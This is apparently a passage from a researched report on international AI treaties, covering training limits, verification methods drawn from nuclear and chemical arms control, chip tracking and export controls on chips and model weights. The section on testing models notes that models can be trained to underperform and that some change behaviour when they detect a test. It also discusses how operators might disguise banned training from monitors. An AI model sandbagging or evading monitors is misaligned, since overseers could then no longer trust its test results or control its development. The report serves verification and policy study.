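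Under the proposal, developers would promise not to pass a common limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. In *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, Stanciuc (2026) reported that Pachocki had not said where the first limit should be or when it should start. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, but does not know what they will be. Stanciuc also reported that OpenAI's scores had improved from roughly 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 for its latest models. Cotra and Denain put the recent fall in log-perplexity at 0.156 a year. At that rate, a model at 0.8 would be followed by one at 0.7 in about eight months, which is less time than most treaty conferences take to prepare.

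Perplexity has an advantage over compute as a treaty limit. Better training methods let a model reach a lower perplexity with the same compute, so a perplexity limit accounts for them without being adjusted. A developer can also monitor perplexity during training and stop before crossing the limit.

Perplexity measures only the main training run. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although they were released almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, and a perplexity limit would have missed that progress.

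Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates the size of this gap from 19 reasoning models with published weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with equal perplexity, scores on an index of many capability tests rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models. So about half the progress (52%, plausible range 35% to 75%) would have continued under a perplexity cap. Ivanov does not know whether this holds for the leading companies' private models. The estimate may also be too low, because developers who could not improve the main training run would put more effort into other ways of improving their models.

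The scores are also hard to compare between companies. Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which makes each token easier to guess and lowers the score, according to *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for this is not hard, and Ivanov's analysis did adjust for it. Deliberate manipulation would be harder to correct. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It could be as capable as any other model, but its perplexity would be infinite because it gives some real text a probability of zero. A company trying to stay within a legal limit would have a reason to look for subtler tricks of this kind.

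Perplexity is therefore a useful addition to a compute limit but a poor replacement for one. It would show when better methods had made the limit too high, at least for the main training run.

### Limits on use

A treaty could also leave models alone and forbid certain uses, as the BWC and CWC do with pathogens and chemicals. This line would not go out of date as software improves, because designing a nerve agent for an attack would still be forbidden. But it would give inspectors no number to check and no warning before someone misuses a model. It also would not cover a system that causes harm without a hostile user.

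A compute threshold can still depend partly on a model's use. President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report most models above 10^26 FLOP, but lowered the threshold to 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Under the MIRI draft, a two-thirds vote of the treaty's council could allow training runs above the usual limit for purposes such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles. Thresholds that vary by use match the danger more closely than a single number, but developers would have an incentive to describe a general-purpose model as a medical one.

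### Changing the line

The CWC's drafters expected its lists to need revision, so they made the annexes easier to change than the main text. A single party can block an amendment to the main text by voting against it at the amendment conference. For a technical change to an annex, the Executive Council has up to 90 days to make a recommendation. If the Council supports the change, it is approved unless a party objects within another 90 days, in which case the full conference decides. The change normally takes effect 180 days after the parties are notified of its approval, which is why the Novichok agents came under the new rules within months of the parties' vote.

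Even without an objection, a change can take about a year. This is acceptable for chemicals, because the purpose test covers a new nerve agent even before it is listed. An AI compute limit would have no such safeguard unless negotiators added one. By the time a correction took effect, the limit would be three times too high at a threefold yearly gain, and ten times too high at a tenfold gain.

The MIRI draft allows much faster changes. Its director-general could change the compute limits or the maximum size of unmonitored clusters immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless a majority of the 15-member council approved it. The drafters describe their numbers as guesses that need further study, so they needed a way to correct them quickly. They acknowledge that world leaders may hesitate to give technical experts so much power.

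Existing AI laws fall between these two. The European Commission can change the EU's figure itself unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. In California, a state agency must recommend updates every year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

Changing the limit quickly would make planning harder for everyone who must obey it. A company might start a six-month run of 8 × 10^23 FLOP in January, legally and with the agency's knowledge, and find in March that the limit had dropped to 3 × 10^23. The treaty would need to settle whether the company could finish the run, whether it could keep a model it had already trained above the new limit, and who would pay for chips it could no longer use. Fauchet (2026), in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, expects any standard agreed now to need revisiting within a year or two, and a large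 data centre can take longer than that to plan and build.

Criminal law makes the problem worse. Parties to the CWC must punish private violations, and an AI treaty would probably need the same rule. People should be able to know in advance what counts as a crime, so a parliament may be unwilling to let a foreign official redefine an offence overnight. The parliament could allow only orders to stop as a way of enforcing sudden changes, and reserve prison sentences for violations of limits that had been in force for some months.

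Negotiators could recover some certainty by publishing a schedule of limits in advance. If the limit started at 10^24 FLOP and fell to a third each year, it would be about 3.3 × 10^23 after one year and 1.1 × 10^23 after two. Companies could plan around those figures, and the director-general would need emergency powers only for surprises. But if the real gain were tenfold a year, the limit would be 11 times too high after two years. If the gain were only twofold, the limit would forbid models that were no more dangerous than those it had allowed at the start.

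## Could compliance with an AI treaty be verified?

A limit on AI training is of little use unless governments can find out when someone breaks it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a halt to the most dangerous AI development, and make verification a key part of the agreement because the parties do not trust each other. In more than fifty years of weapons treaties, inspectors have been good at checking sites a state has declared and much worse at finding sites it has hidden.

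### The nuclear record

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how IAEA inspectors check a state's declarations of nuclear material, much as auditors check accounts. They count items, weigh containers, measure radiation, send samples to laboratories and compare buildings with their plans. Between visits, cameras and tamper-evident seals show whether anyone has touched stored material. Inspectors typically visit every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly the state could turn the material into a bomb.

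Inspectors cannot measure everything precisely, so they choose containers at random. If a state has removed material from a share *f* of the containers in a large store, the chance that *n* random checks all miss it is (1 − *f*)^*n*. A 90% chance of finding at least one container with missing material takes 22 checks if a tenth of the containers are affected, and 230 if one in a hundred is. The IAEA aims for a 90% to 95% chance of detection for the most sensitive material. A state could instead take a lot from a few containers, but inspectors also make quick, rough measurements of many containers, which would reveal a large loss.

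The NPT's standard safeguards have worked at the facilities they cover. Baker found no case in which a state tried to divert enough material for a bomb from one of these facilities. States that wanted a bomb built secret facilities instead.

Iraq nearly built a nuclear weapon in secret. Its programme operated in buildings next to ones that inspectors visited, and outsiders learned how far it had got only after a US-led coalition defeated Iraq in 1991. Inspectors working under the standard inspection agreement were not equipped to look for undeclared plants. According to the experts Baker cites, the agreement's negotiators had expected intelligence agencies to find such plants, doubted that most states could build a complete fuel cycle alone, and thought wider access was politically unacceptable. Iran, Libya and Syria also built secret nuclear facilities under the same kind of agreement.

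Governments responded with the Additional Protocol, which the IAEA approved in 1997. States that accept it must also report on uranium mines, centrifuge factories and research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit almost any location, usually on 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces to collect particles of uranium or plutonium. They still rely on national intelligence agencies to tell them where to look.

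Baker knew of no state that had tried to build or run a secret fuel plant while the protocol was in force there. That is encouraging, but the system has rarely been tested, since Iran is the only known case of a state pursuing nuclear weapons under the protocol. The system is also slow. In 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states with both agreements in force had undeclared material or activities.

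The first inspections in North Korea, in 1992, showed that the country had produced more plutonium than it had declared. Diplomats then tried for more than a decade to stop the programme, but failed.

Iran's case shows the strengths and limits of inspection. According to Wasil and colleagues, an opposition group exposed secret Iranian sites in 2002, and the IAEA then confirmed that Iran had broken its obligations. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, inspectors also monitored centrifuge production and uranium mines, and they reported that Iran was complying, including for a time after the United States withdrew in 2018. Inspectors later found processed uranium in samples from three undeclared sites, which Iran struggled to explain. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in 2021. After Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment plants in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation, and inspectors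 could no longer account for about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%.

### The chemical and biological record

The OPCW's greatest success was supervising the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical agent. Inspectors stayed at the destruction plants whenever the plants were operating and compared what went in with what the state had declared. This is about as easy as verification gets, because the agent is bulky, the owner wants to show that it is gone, and nobody can restore it afterwards.

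Syria joined the CWC in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus led the United States to threaten air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and the OPCW verified their destruction. But its declaration was incomplete, and OPCW investigators later concluded that its forces had kept using sarin and chlorine. The other parties suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. Inspectors could verify the destruction of undeclared bombs in 2026 only because a new government had taken power and was cooperating.

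For such cases, the CWC lets any party demand a challenge inspection of any site in another party's territory, and the accused state cannot refuse. The Executive Council can stop an inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. No state has requested a challenge inspection in the 29 years since the convention took effect. The accusing government may have to reveal how its spies learned about the site, and if inspectors find nothing, it may face embarrassment and a demand for an inspection in return. After the 2018 Novichok attack in England, Britain asked the OPCW to analyse samples collected there but did not demand an inspection in Russia.

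The Soviet Union signed the BWC in 1972 and then expanded its biological weapons programme, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments learned the programme's true size from defectors, beginning with the scientist Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989.

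Even if the BWC had provided for inspections, inspectors might have struggled to recognise the programme, because the tanks that grow bacteria for vaccines can also grow anthrax. From 1995 the parties negotiated a protocol to deal with this. By 2001 they had a draft of about 200 pages, under which states would declare their most relevant laboratories and plants, allow visits to some of them, and accept investigations of suspected violations.

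The United States rejected the draft protocol in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch a determined cheat and that visits would endanger military and commercial secrets. Both concerns had some basis. A visitor who saw only ordinary equipment would learn little about its purpose, while one who took samples might leave with a drug company's most valuable strain of bacteria. Any change that addressed one objection made the other worse, since more thorough inspections would expose more secrets. Many American allies thought that even an imperfect protocol would make cheating riskier. The parties have never agreed on a replacement.

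AI presents the same dilemma, which is why Vaynman and Volpe expect it to fall into their "dead zone".

### What an AI inspector would check

Baker compared AI with nuclear technology and found two especially important differences. Enriching uranium scatters distinctive particles, while computing leaves no comparable trace. But the supply chain for advanced chips is highly concentrated, while uranium and the plants that process it are more spread out.

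Baker, who did most of this research as a contractor for OpenAI, was cautiously optimistic, concluding that states could reduce the main problems to ones they had already managed in nuclear arms control. Engineers would first need secure and affordable ways to check what chips were doing without exposing secrets, and governments would need a limited inspection system that they could expand later.

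*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, adapted an IAEA framework to AI activities that use thousands of advanced chips for months. Inspectors would have to confirm that declarations are accurate, that declared work follows the rules, and that no undeclared work is taking place at known or hidden sites. In practice, they would have to answer four questions.

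| Question | Main methods | Readiness | Nearest weapons-treaty practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where are the chips? | Declarations, counts, serial numbers | Ready, if inspectors have access | IAEA material accounting |
| What are they computing? | Logs, repeated calculations, power and network sensors | Simple checks ready; cheat-resistant ones at the pilot stage | IAEA cameras and seals; gate checks at missile factories |
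| What can a model do? | Tests on secure hardware | Pilots only, and the tests are immature | Laboratory analysis of samples |
| Are there undeclared sites? | Satellites, sales records, whistleblowers, spies | Good for large sites, poor for small ones | Additional Protocol visits; challenge inspections |

### Where are the chips?

Owners would declare their chips, and inspectors would visit data centres to count them, check for tampering and install cameras. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its work on verification says that inspections like these could begin almost immediately with current technology. Baker roughly estimated that they would cost about as much as nuclear inspections or less, if they covered only data centres. The IAEA spent about $150 million on verification in 2022.

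Chips could also help verify their own locations. A server sends a chip a message and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is at most 1,500 km away, and timings from several servers can narrow down its location. But the chip must prove its identity with a secret key, and MIRI warns that current chips would not protect the key from a well-resourced attacker.

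The hardest part would be the opening inventory, as it was in North Korea. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch AI data to show how much outsiders can already trace. Of about 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI has linked 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.1 million to China without naming the owners, and nearly 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. It has matched only 15% of the chips to specific buildings, though it looked only for large, visible sites. Governments with legal powers could find many more, but even a 1% error would leave about 200,000 chips unaccounted for.

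### What are the chips computing?

Counting chips does not show what they are used for, so one solution is to repeat some of the work. A company would keep a log of its training runs, with saved copies of the model from different stages. Inspectors would pick parts of the log at random, rerun the calculations on chips that both sides trusted, and check that the results roughly matched. The sampling arithmetic is the same as for nuclear containers, provided each check reliably exposes a false entry. Baker and colleagues warn that a company might be able to fake results that pass such a check, so inspectors would need further tests.

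Inspectors cannot find unlogged work by repeating logged work, but they could look for it by measuring a data centre's electricity use and comparing it with what the declared work should need. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic. But those tests involved cooperative operators, and nobody has systematically tested the software against operators trying to disguise their work.

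Even a small measurement error could hide a banned training run. If inspectors could account for the work of a data centre with 100,000 H100 chips to within 1%, they could still miss the work of 1,000 chips. At 40% of full speed, 1,000 chips would take about a month to complete a 10^24 FLOP training run, which MIRI's draft treaty would ban. The same error would matter much less under a treaty that covered only the very largest training runs.

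Another approach is to monitor the data entering and leaving a data centre's computers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a device that would record this traffic in a way that both sides could trust. American and Soviet inspectors once monitored missile factories in a similar way. Teams of 30 lived near the other country's plants, watched the fence and checked any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile, but did not enter the factory.

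In theory, the best evidence would come from the chips, which could securely record the work they do. Ansari rated 20 hardware methods and found that those most useful for a treaty were the least mature. Meters built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread. Such features also have a poor security record. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report listing 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in the relevant security technologies of Intel and its rival AMD. If existing chips proved too insecure, replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

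Ansari argues that a treaty needs only chips that show when someone has tampered with them, not chips that are tamper-proof. IAEA seals work this way. A thief can cut one, but the inspector will notice. This standard is sensible and makes the engineering problem easier, but it works only if inspectors can return to examine the chips.

Engineers have begun to test some of these ideas. Amodo, which sells hardware engineering and has an interest in the field's success, says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building a pilot system that repeats calculations on a rack of Nvidia chips. Another firm, Lucid Computing, has assigned a government-funded team to try to defeat its monitoring equipment and publish the results, including failures. These methods most need independent attacks with published failures, because so much of the evidence comes from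 operators who were not trying to cheat.

A treaty that restricted research as well as training would be harder to check, because a small experiment uses little power and few chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible methods, including search warrants, reviews of training code and whistleblower protections. Some are not ready for use, and Scher acknowledges that others may prove undesirable.

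### What can a model do?

If a treaty limited the dangerous abilities of AI models, inspectors would have to test the models without stealing them. Some chips have a feature called confidential computing, which lets two parties combine secret data in a protected part of the hardware. The company would supply its model and the inspectors their questions, and only the agreed result would come out. The UK AI Security Institute has tried this with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. The same weaknesses in chip security apply here, so Baker and colleagues suggest repeating the tests on separate hardware.

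Inspectors would also need to know that they were testing the right model, because a company could submit a weaker version and keep the stronger one. Secure hardware could record a digital fingerprint of the weights during training and use, and inspectors could check that it matched the model they tested.

Tests can show that an AI model has a dangerous ability, but a low score cannot prove that the ability is absent. A developer can train a model to perform badly on certain questions, and some models change their behaviour when they detect a test. The OPCW has a simpler task when it sends a sample to a laboratory, because sarin gives the same result whether or not anyone wants to hide it.

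### Are there undeclared sites?

Koopmanschap and Barten studied how well each part of a verification system would work as dangerous training needed fewer chips. They expect the search for hidden sites to fail first. Inspectors can still monitor each chip at a known site when the limit falls, but a smaller secret data centre looks more like an ordinary building, and inspectors have more such buildings to search.

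Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, mainly by their cooling equipment. That is enough power for about 10,000 H100s. Running at 40% of full speed, a site just below this size could complete a training run large enough to be banned under the MIRI draft in about three days, and would need about ten months to reach the 10^26 FLOP threshold in California's law. So satellites would help enforce a limit on the very largest models, but not one as strict as MIRI's.

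People may be a better source of information. The published credits for GPT-4 list 287 contributors and those for Google's Gemini list 1,254, without counting many of the people who built and ran the data centres. Baker and colleagues recommend regular private meetings between staff and inspectors, with rewards and protection for anyone who reports a violation, none of which needs new technology. But a government could limit a secret project to a few carefully vetted people, and the project will need fewer people as AI takes over more of the research. Even Biopreparat, which employed tens of thousands of people, had no important defector until 17 years after the Soviet Union signed the BWC.

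Inspectors would still need permission to follow up a tip. The Additional Protocol is a better model for this than the CWC's challenge inspections, because the IAEA can ask for access itself and no government has to make a public accusation.

### The sceptics' case

Sceptics doubt that any of this would make verification reliable. Diverted plutonium leaves a shortfall in the accounts, but a data centre that switches from answering customers' questions to training a forbidden model still has the same chips in the same racks. Its power use and network traffic may change, but these are indirect clues that a violator could try to disguise.

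Model weights are even harder to account for. DeepSeek-V3's weights take up about 700 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. When South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons, the IAEA could compare the uranium the country declared with the amount its enrichment plant could have produced. But copying a file uses up no material, so inspectors could never calculate how many copies should exist.

Supporters of verification reply that a stolen or hidden copy of a model still needs chips to run. A few chips can run one copy, but serving millions of users or doing a large amount of research takes a data centre. Baker and colleagues therefore limit their claims to large-scale development and use. This is a fair answer for a treaty meant to slow the race between leading companies, but not for one meant to keep a dangerous model from a small group.

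Compliance would be easiest to verify at large data centres, which are hard to hide and which inspectors can visit. Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that states could verify rules on AI work in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, but that some other AI activities would be much harder to check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) adds that physical access can often substitute for verification technology that does not exist yet.

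### Full access to the companies

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a guest commentary, takes that idea furthest by proposing that the United States and China send inspectors into each other's main AI companies. The inspectors would work beside the staff, question them, and have read-only access to messages, code, work logs and records of computer use. They could also use AI to search this material for signs of a violation. The commentary calls this "whole-lab inspection" and argues that it needs no new technology, because companies already keep most of the records.

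Such inspectors could check rules that can't be checked by measuring power use, such as a ban on letting AI systems do AI research without supervision. A company would find it very hard to hide a large project from people who could read its internal messages. This is probably the most reliable of the proposals for checking declared companies in the near future.

Whole-lab inspection would expose nearly all of the companies' secrets. AI Frontiers argues that this would change little because states can already steal those secrets easily. That understates the problem, since governments seldom give away information just because a rival might steal it, and the United States rejected much more limited visits to drug companies in 2001. American and Russian inspectors did enter each other's missile bases, but their hosts covered the warheads so that inspectors could count them without seeing their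 design. Whole-lab inspection would not allow similar concealment. It could also help a country cheat, since its inspectors could take home a rival's best training methods, and a secret project could use them to train a model with fewer chips.

Inspectors inside the known companies would also not see a secret government laboratory, just as inspectors in Iraq had good access to the declared buildings but missed the work hidden elsewhere. The commentary proposes looking for such laboratories by comparing chip makers' sales records with declared data centres, backed by satellite images and electricity data. That should reveal a very large project, but it depends on the same incomplete inventory of chips that Koopmanschap and Barten describe.

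### How much certainty is enough?

Arms control has never required verification to catch every violation. Paul Nitze, an adviser to President Ronald Reagan, told the US Senate in 1988 that verification was effective if it revealed a militarily significant violation in time for the United States to respond and deny the other side any benefit. The United States and the Soviet Union each had thousands of warheads, so a few missiles that inspectors missed would not have changed the balance between them.

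An AI treaty might not have that cushion. If one secret training run could give a state a lasting military advantage, or produce a system that nobody could control, inspectors would have to find it before it finished. If they had a 10% chance each month of discovering a hidden project, they would have a 72% chance of finding one that took a year, but only a 34% chance if better training methods cut the time to four months.

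Combining several methods would improve detection. Three independent checks, each with a 70% chance of detecting a violation, would together catch 97% of violations. Real checks are not fully independent, however, because a well-hidden site with a small, loyal staff could escape several of them. Baker and colleagues also point out that a violator will choose the route where detection is least likely. Excellent monitoring of declared data centres would therefore do little to deter a state that could build a secret one.

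The potential gain from cheating matters as much as the chance of detection. If a government expects inspectors to catch it nine times out of ten, cheating makes sense only if the gain from success would be more than nine times the loss from being caught. Few violations of a rule on safety testing would bring that much, but a government might think that sole control of a far more powerful AI system would.

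Negotiators could gain warning time by setting the limit well below the level they fear, because a violator would then have to break the rules for many months before reaching that level. But a lower limit would also cover smaller sites, which are the hardest for inspectors to find. A stricter treaty would therefore give more warning of the violations inspectors could detect, but more violations would escape detection.

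Putting the burden of proof on the inspected state could also make up for some uncertainty. The IAEA can report a state to the Security Council just because it cannot verify that the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. An AI agency with the same power could respond to a locked door or a missing log without first proving a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest that it could ask for an explanation, then demand closer inspection, and then require a temporary shutdown of the suspect chips. This would work only if the parties were willing to act on suspicion, and no party to the CWC has ever requested a challenge inspection.

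Governments would also have to compare an imperfect treaty with no treaty. Without a treaty, a rival can train the same model openly, with its best researchers and all its chips. A treaty that forced the rival to use a small hidden site and a few trusted people would slow its work even if inspectors never found the site.

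## Can chips and model weights be controlled like uranium?

Governments can slow even an undetected violator by restricting sales of what it needs. They have long used such supply controls against nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. For AI, they could control advanced chips, which few companies can make, and model weights, which are easy to copy.

### How supply controls support the treaties

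The NPT's export rule covers equipment specially designed to process nuclear material but does not list the specific items, so exporting countries began meeting in 1971 to write a list. In 1974, India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The test persuaded the main exporters to form the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 member governments, including the United States, Russia and China.

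Supplier groups are informal arrangements whose members agree on a control list and enforce it through their own laws. A company needs a licence to export a listed item, and its government can refuse or attach conditions. The Australia Group supports the CWC and the BWC in the same way, with lists of chemicals, pathogens and production equipment. Governments formed it in 1985, after Iraq used chemical weapons made partly from ingredients it had bought from Western companies.

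Export-control lists omit some goods that weapons programmes use. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq's nuclear programme had relied heavily on ordinary industrial goods. Governments responded by lengthening the lists and adding catch-all controls, which cover unlisted items when the end use is a weapon. For example, an exporter does not need a licence to sell an unlisted pump to a dairy, but does need one if it knows the buyer is making nerve gas.

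Catch-all controls already apply to AI. Kolja Brockmann explains in an analysis for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) that they can cover unlisted software and technology destined for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. BIS, the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau, also warned companies in May 2025 that these controls could apply to chips used to train AI models, according to Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). But catch-all controls usually depend on what the exporter knows about the buyer, so buyers can evade them by lying.

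### Chips compared with fissile material

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for controlling chips. It argues that compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms because outsiders can detect large data centres, suppliers can deny chips to a buyer, regulators can count chips, and few companies make them. The paper recommends excluding small-scale computing from controls.

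*Regulating AI Is Easier Than You Think* (2024), from the American security think tank CNAS, credits controls on weapons-grade uranium and plutonium with helping to limit nuclear weapons to nine countries, while 32 run nuclear power stations. It proposes similar controls on chips, chipmaking machines, data centres and trained models.

| Property | Fissile material | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
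| Scarcity | Natural uranium is common; bomb-grade material requires an enrichment or reprocessing plant | About 20 million exist, and factories add more every month |
| Suppliers | A few large companies sell enrichment, but more than a dozen countries have mastered it | One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the best chips, with machines from one Dutch company, ASML |
| Detectability | Emits radiation and leaves traces | No traces, though large data centres are visible |
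| Shelf life | Thousands of years or more | A few years before newer chips outclass them |
| Substitutes | None for a bomb | Weaker chips, rented chips and better training methods |
| Civilian demand | Mostly for power stations, which do not need bomb-grade material | Very high, and for the same chips that train frontier models |

A violator would need a much larger share of the world's chips than of its highly enriched uranium. Completing a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, with H100 chips running at 40% of full speed, would take about 32,500 chips, since each would perform about 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP. That is roughly one in every 600 chips worldwide. The world has more than 1,200 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, and the IAEA's significant quantity contains 25 kg of uranium-235, so a bomb-maker needs only about one part in 50,000. Chip controls can therefore let through a much larger share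 of the supply than uranium controls can and still prevent a training run of that size.

The short life of chips also makes them easier to control. A state that hid bomb-grade uranium in 1990 could still use it today, but a country that loses its chip suppliers falls behind within a few years. Better training methods partly offset this by getting more out of old chips.

The comparison is weakest on civilian demand. Power stations mostly use uranium enriched to less than 5%, while bombs usually need about 90%, so exporters can sell the fuel without selling bomb material. There is no similar gap between the chips that run a customer service program and those that train a frontier model. After the United States restricted exports of its best chips in 2022, Nvidia designed a weaker one, the H800, for sale in China. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, which the United States also barred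 from export to China in 2023.

### How long can governments deny chips?

AI Frontiers argues that suppliers cannot withhold any of AI's inputs for long. It describes nuclear non-proliferation as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that others cannot get elsewhere. The dominance of a few chip companies is temporary, because Chinese companies have strong economic reasons to catch up and the controls encourage customers to look for substitutes. Developers may also need fewer advanced chips in the future. If open models are good enough for most business and military purposes, governments will have less reason to hoard hardware, and controlling it will achieve less.

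The objection is right that chip controls will weaken, but nuclear controls were not permanent barriers either. Pakistan and North Korea got the bomb despite them. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, which opposes such intervention for AI, calls the nuclear regime enormously costly but "at least somewhat enforceable" because enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck. The important difference is how long each kind of control can delay a country. Pakistan spent more than a decade building its enrichment programme, and the amount of uranium it needed did not shrink in that time. A country without advanced chips can use more of the weaker ones while its engineers find ways to reduce the number needed.

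It also matters that most of the countries that could have undercut the nuclear controls had agreed to them. The Soviet Union helped found the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and China joined in 2004. The United States, by contrast, directs its chip controls against China, which has the money and engineers to build its own chip industry. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) already warned companies about the risks of using Ascend chips from China's Huawei.

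Smuggling has also been a serious problem. US authorities suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), the Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. In November 2026, Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026) reported that prosecutors unsealed an indictment on 8 December alleging that a Chinese electronics executive diverted servers to China on Megaspeed's behalf. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

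Chinese companies can also use chips without importing them, by renting time in foreign data centres. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that officials were preparing a rule against this. The Information separately reported that the Nvidia sales to China at the centre of the Megaspeed affair were worth more than $7 billion. At $30,000 a chip, that would buy about 230,000 H100s, enough to run seven of the 90-day training runs described above at the same time. This estimate is rough because much of the money may have gone on newer chips or other server parts, but a leak of that size could supply a leading developer.

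BIS issued the remote-access rule in November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that chips now need a licence if they are for data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also requires licences for many chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk of diversion.

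Nuclear suppliers faced smuggling too, most famously by Abdul Qadeer Khan's network. But a buyer of smuggled centrifuge parts had to assemble thousands of machines and run them for years, which gave intelligence agencies time to notice. Libya bought from Khan for years and never produced a significant amount of enriched uranium. A smuggled AI server works as soon as someone plugs it in, so export controls have to stop the shipment itself.

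### Why weights are different

Chips and uranium are inputs, whereas model weights are the finished product. Sending DeepSeek-V3's weights abroad would take about an hour and a half over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, and the sender would still have the original.

Nuclear technology has no real equivalent to model weights. The nearest is a secret design, such as the centrifuge plans that Khan took from a European company in the 1970s. But a stolen design is useless to someone who cannot build the machine, whereas anyone with enough chips can run stolen weights.

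Model weights are more like a dangerous pathogen than like uranium, because a thief can grow more of a pathogen from a single vial. Governments allow only two laboratories, in the United States and Russia, to keep the smallpox virus, and protecting it depends on guarding those laboratories. Developers can guard weights in a similar way, but they also need copies in many data centres to serve their customers.

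Export control law fits model weights poorly. According to SIPRI's analysis, control lists usually cover software if a developer has "specially designed or modified" it to develop, produce or use a listed item. They cover technical information if it is "required" to reach the performance that makes a listed item subject to control. A model trained on a missile maker's own data might meet these tests, but a general-purpose model normally would not, because it has thousands of uses and its developer didn't design it for any particular one. Published weights are generally exempt even if they would otherwise meet the tests.

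Brockmann also points out that customs officers cannot see a file leave the country. Investigators may need digital forensics to prove someone sent it, and some researchers may not realise they are exporters. He suggests that governments explain how they apply the tests, identify the uses of AI that worry them most, and list specific sensitive systems, such as facial recognition. These steps would help with specialised products but not cover most frontier models. Brockmann warns that export controls cannot cover every transfer of widely useful models without seriously disrupting AI development and trade.

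The United States tried to place frontier model weights directly under export controls. In January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), justifying new controls partly by the risk that AI would help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction. The rule gives the example of a model trained on chemical or biological data that could guide non-experts through designing and producing a weapon.

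According to Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), the rule would have required a licence to export the weights of a model trained with 10^26 FLOP or more, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and 18 allied countries or territories. Because the rule also extended to models trained abroad on controlled chips, few leading models would have fallen outside it.

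The rule exempted all published weights, and any private model less powerful than the most powerful published one. This made sense because a licence requirement cannot restrict access to a capability that anyone can download. The exemption also meant that one company could remove many of its rivals' models from control by publishing a more powerful one.

The rule also rationed chips. Most countries outside the allied group, including several NATO members, would each have had an allowance of 790 million units of processing performance for 2025 to 2027. An H100 scores about 15,840 on that scale (990 trillion operations a second multiplied by 16 bits), so each country could have bought about 50,000 of them. A separate authorisation with strict security conditions would have allowed larger purchases.

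On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and told officials not to enforce it. The controls on weights were therefore never tested in practice. BIS said the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status".

### The order of June 2026

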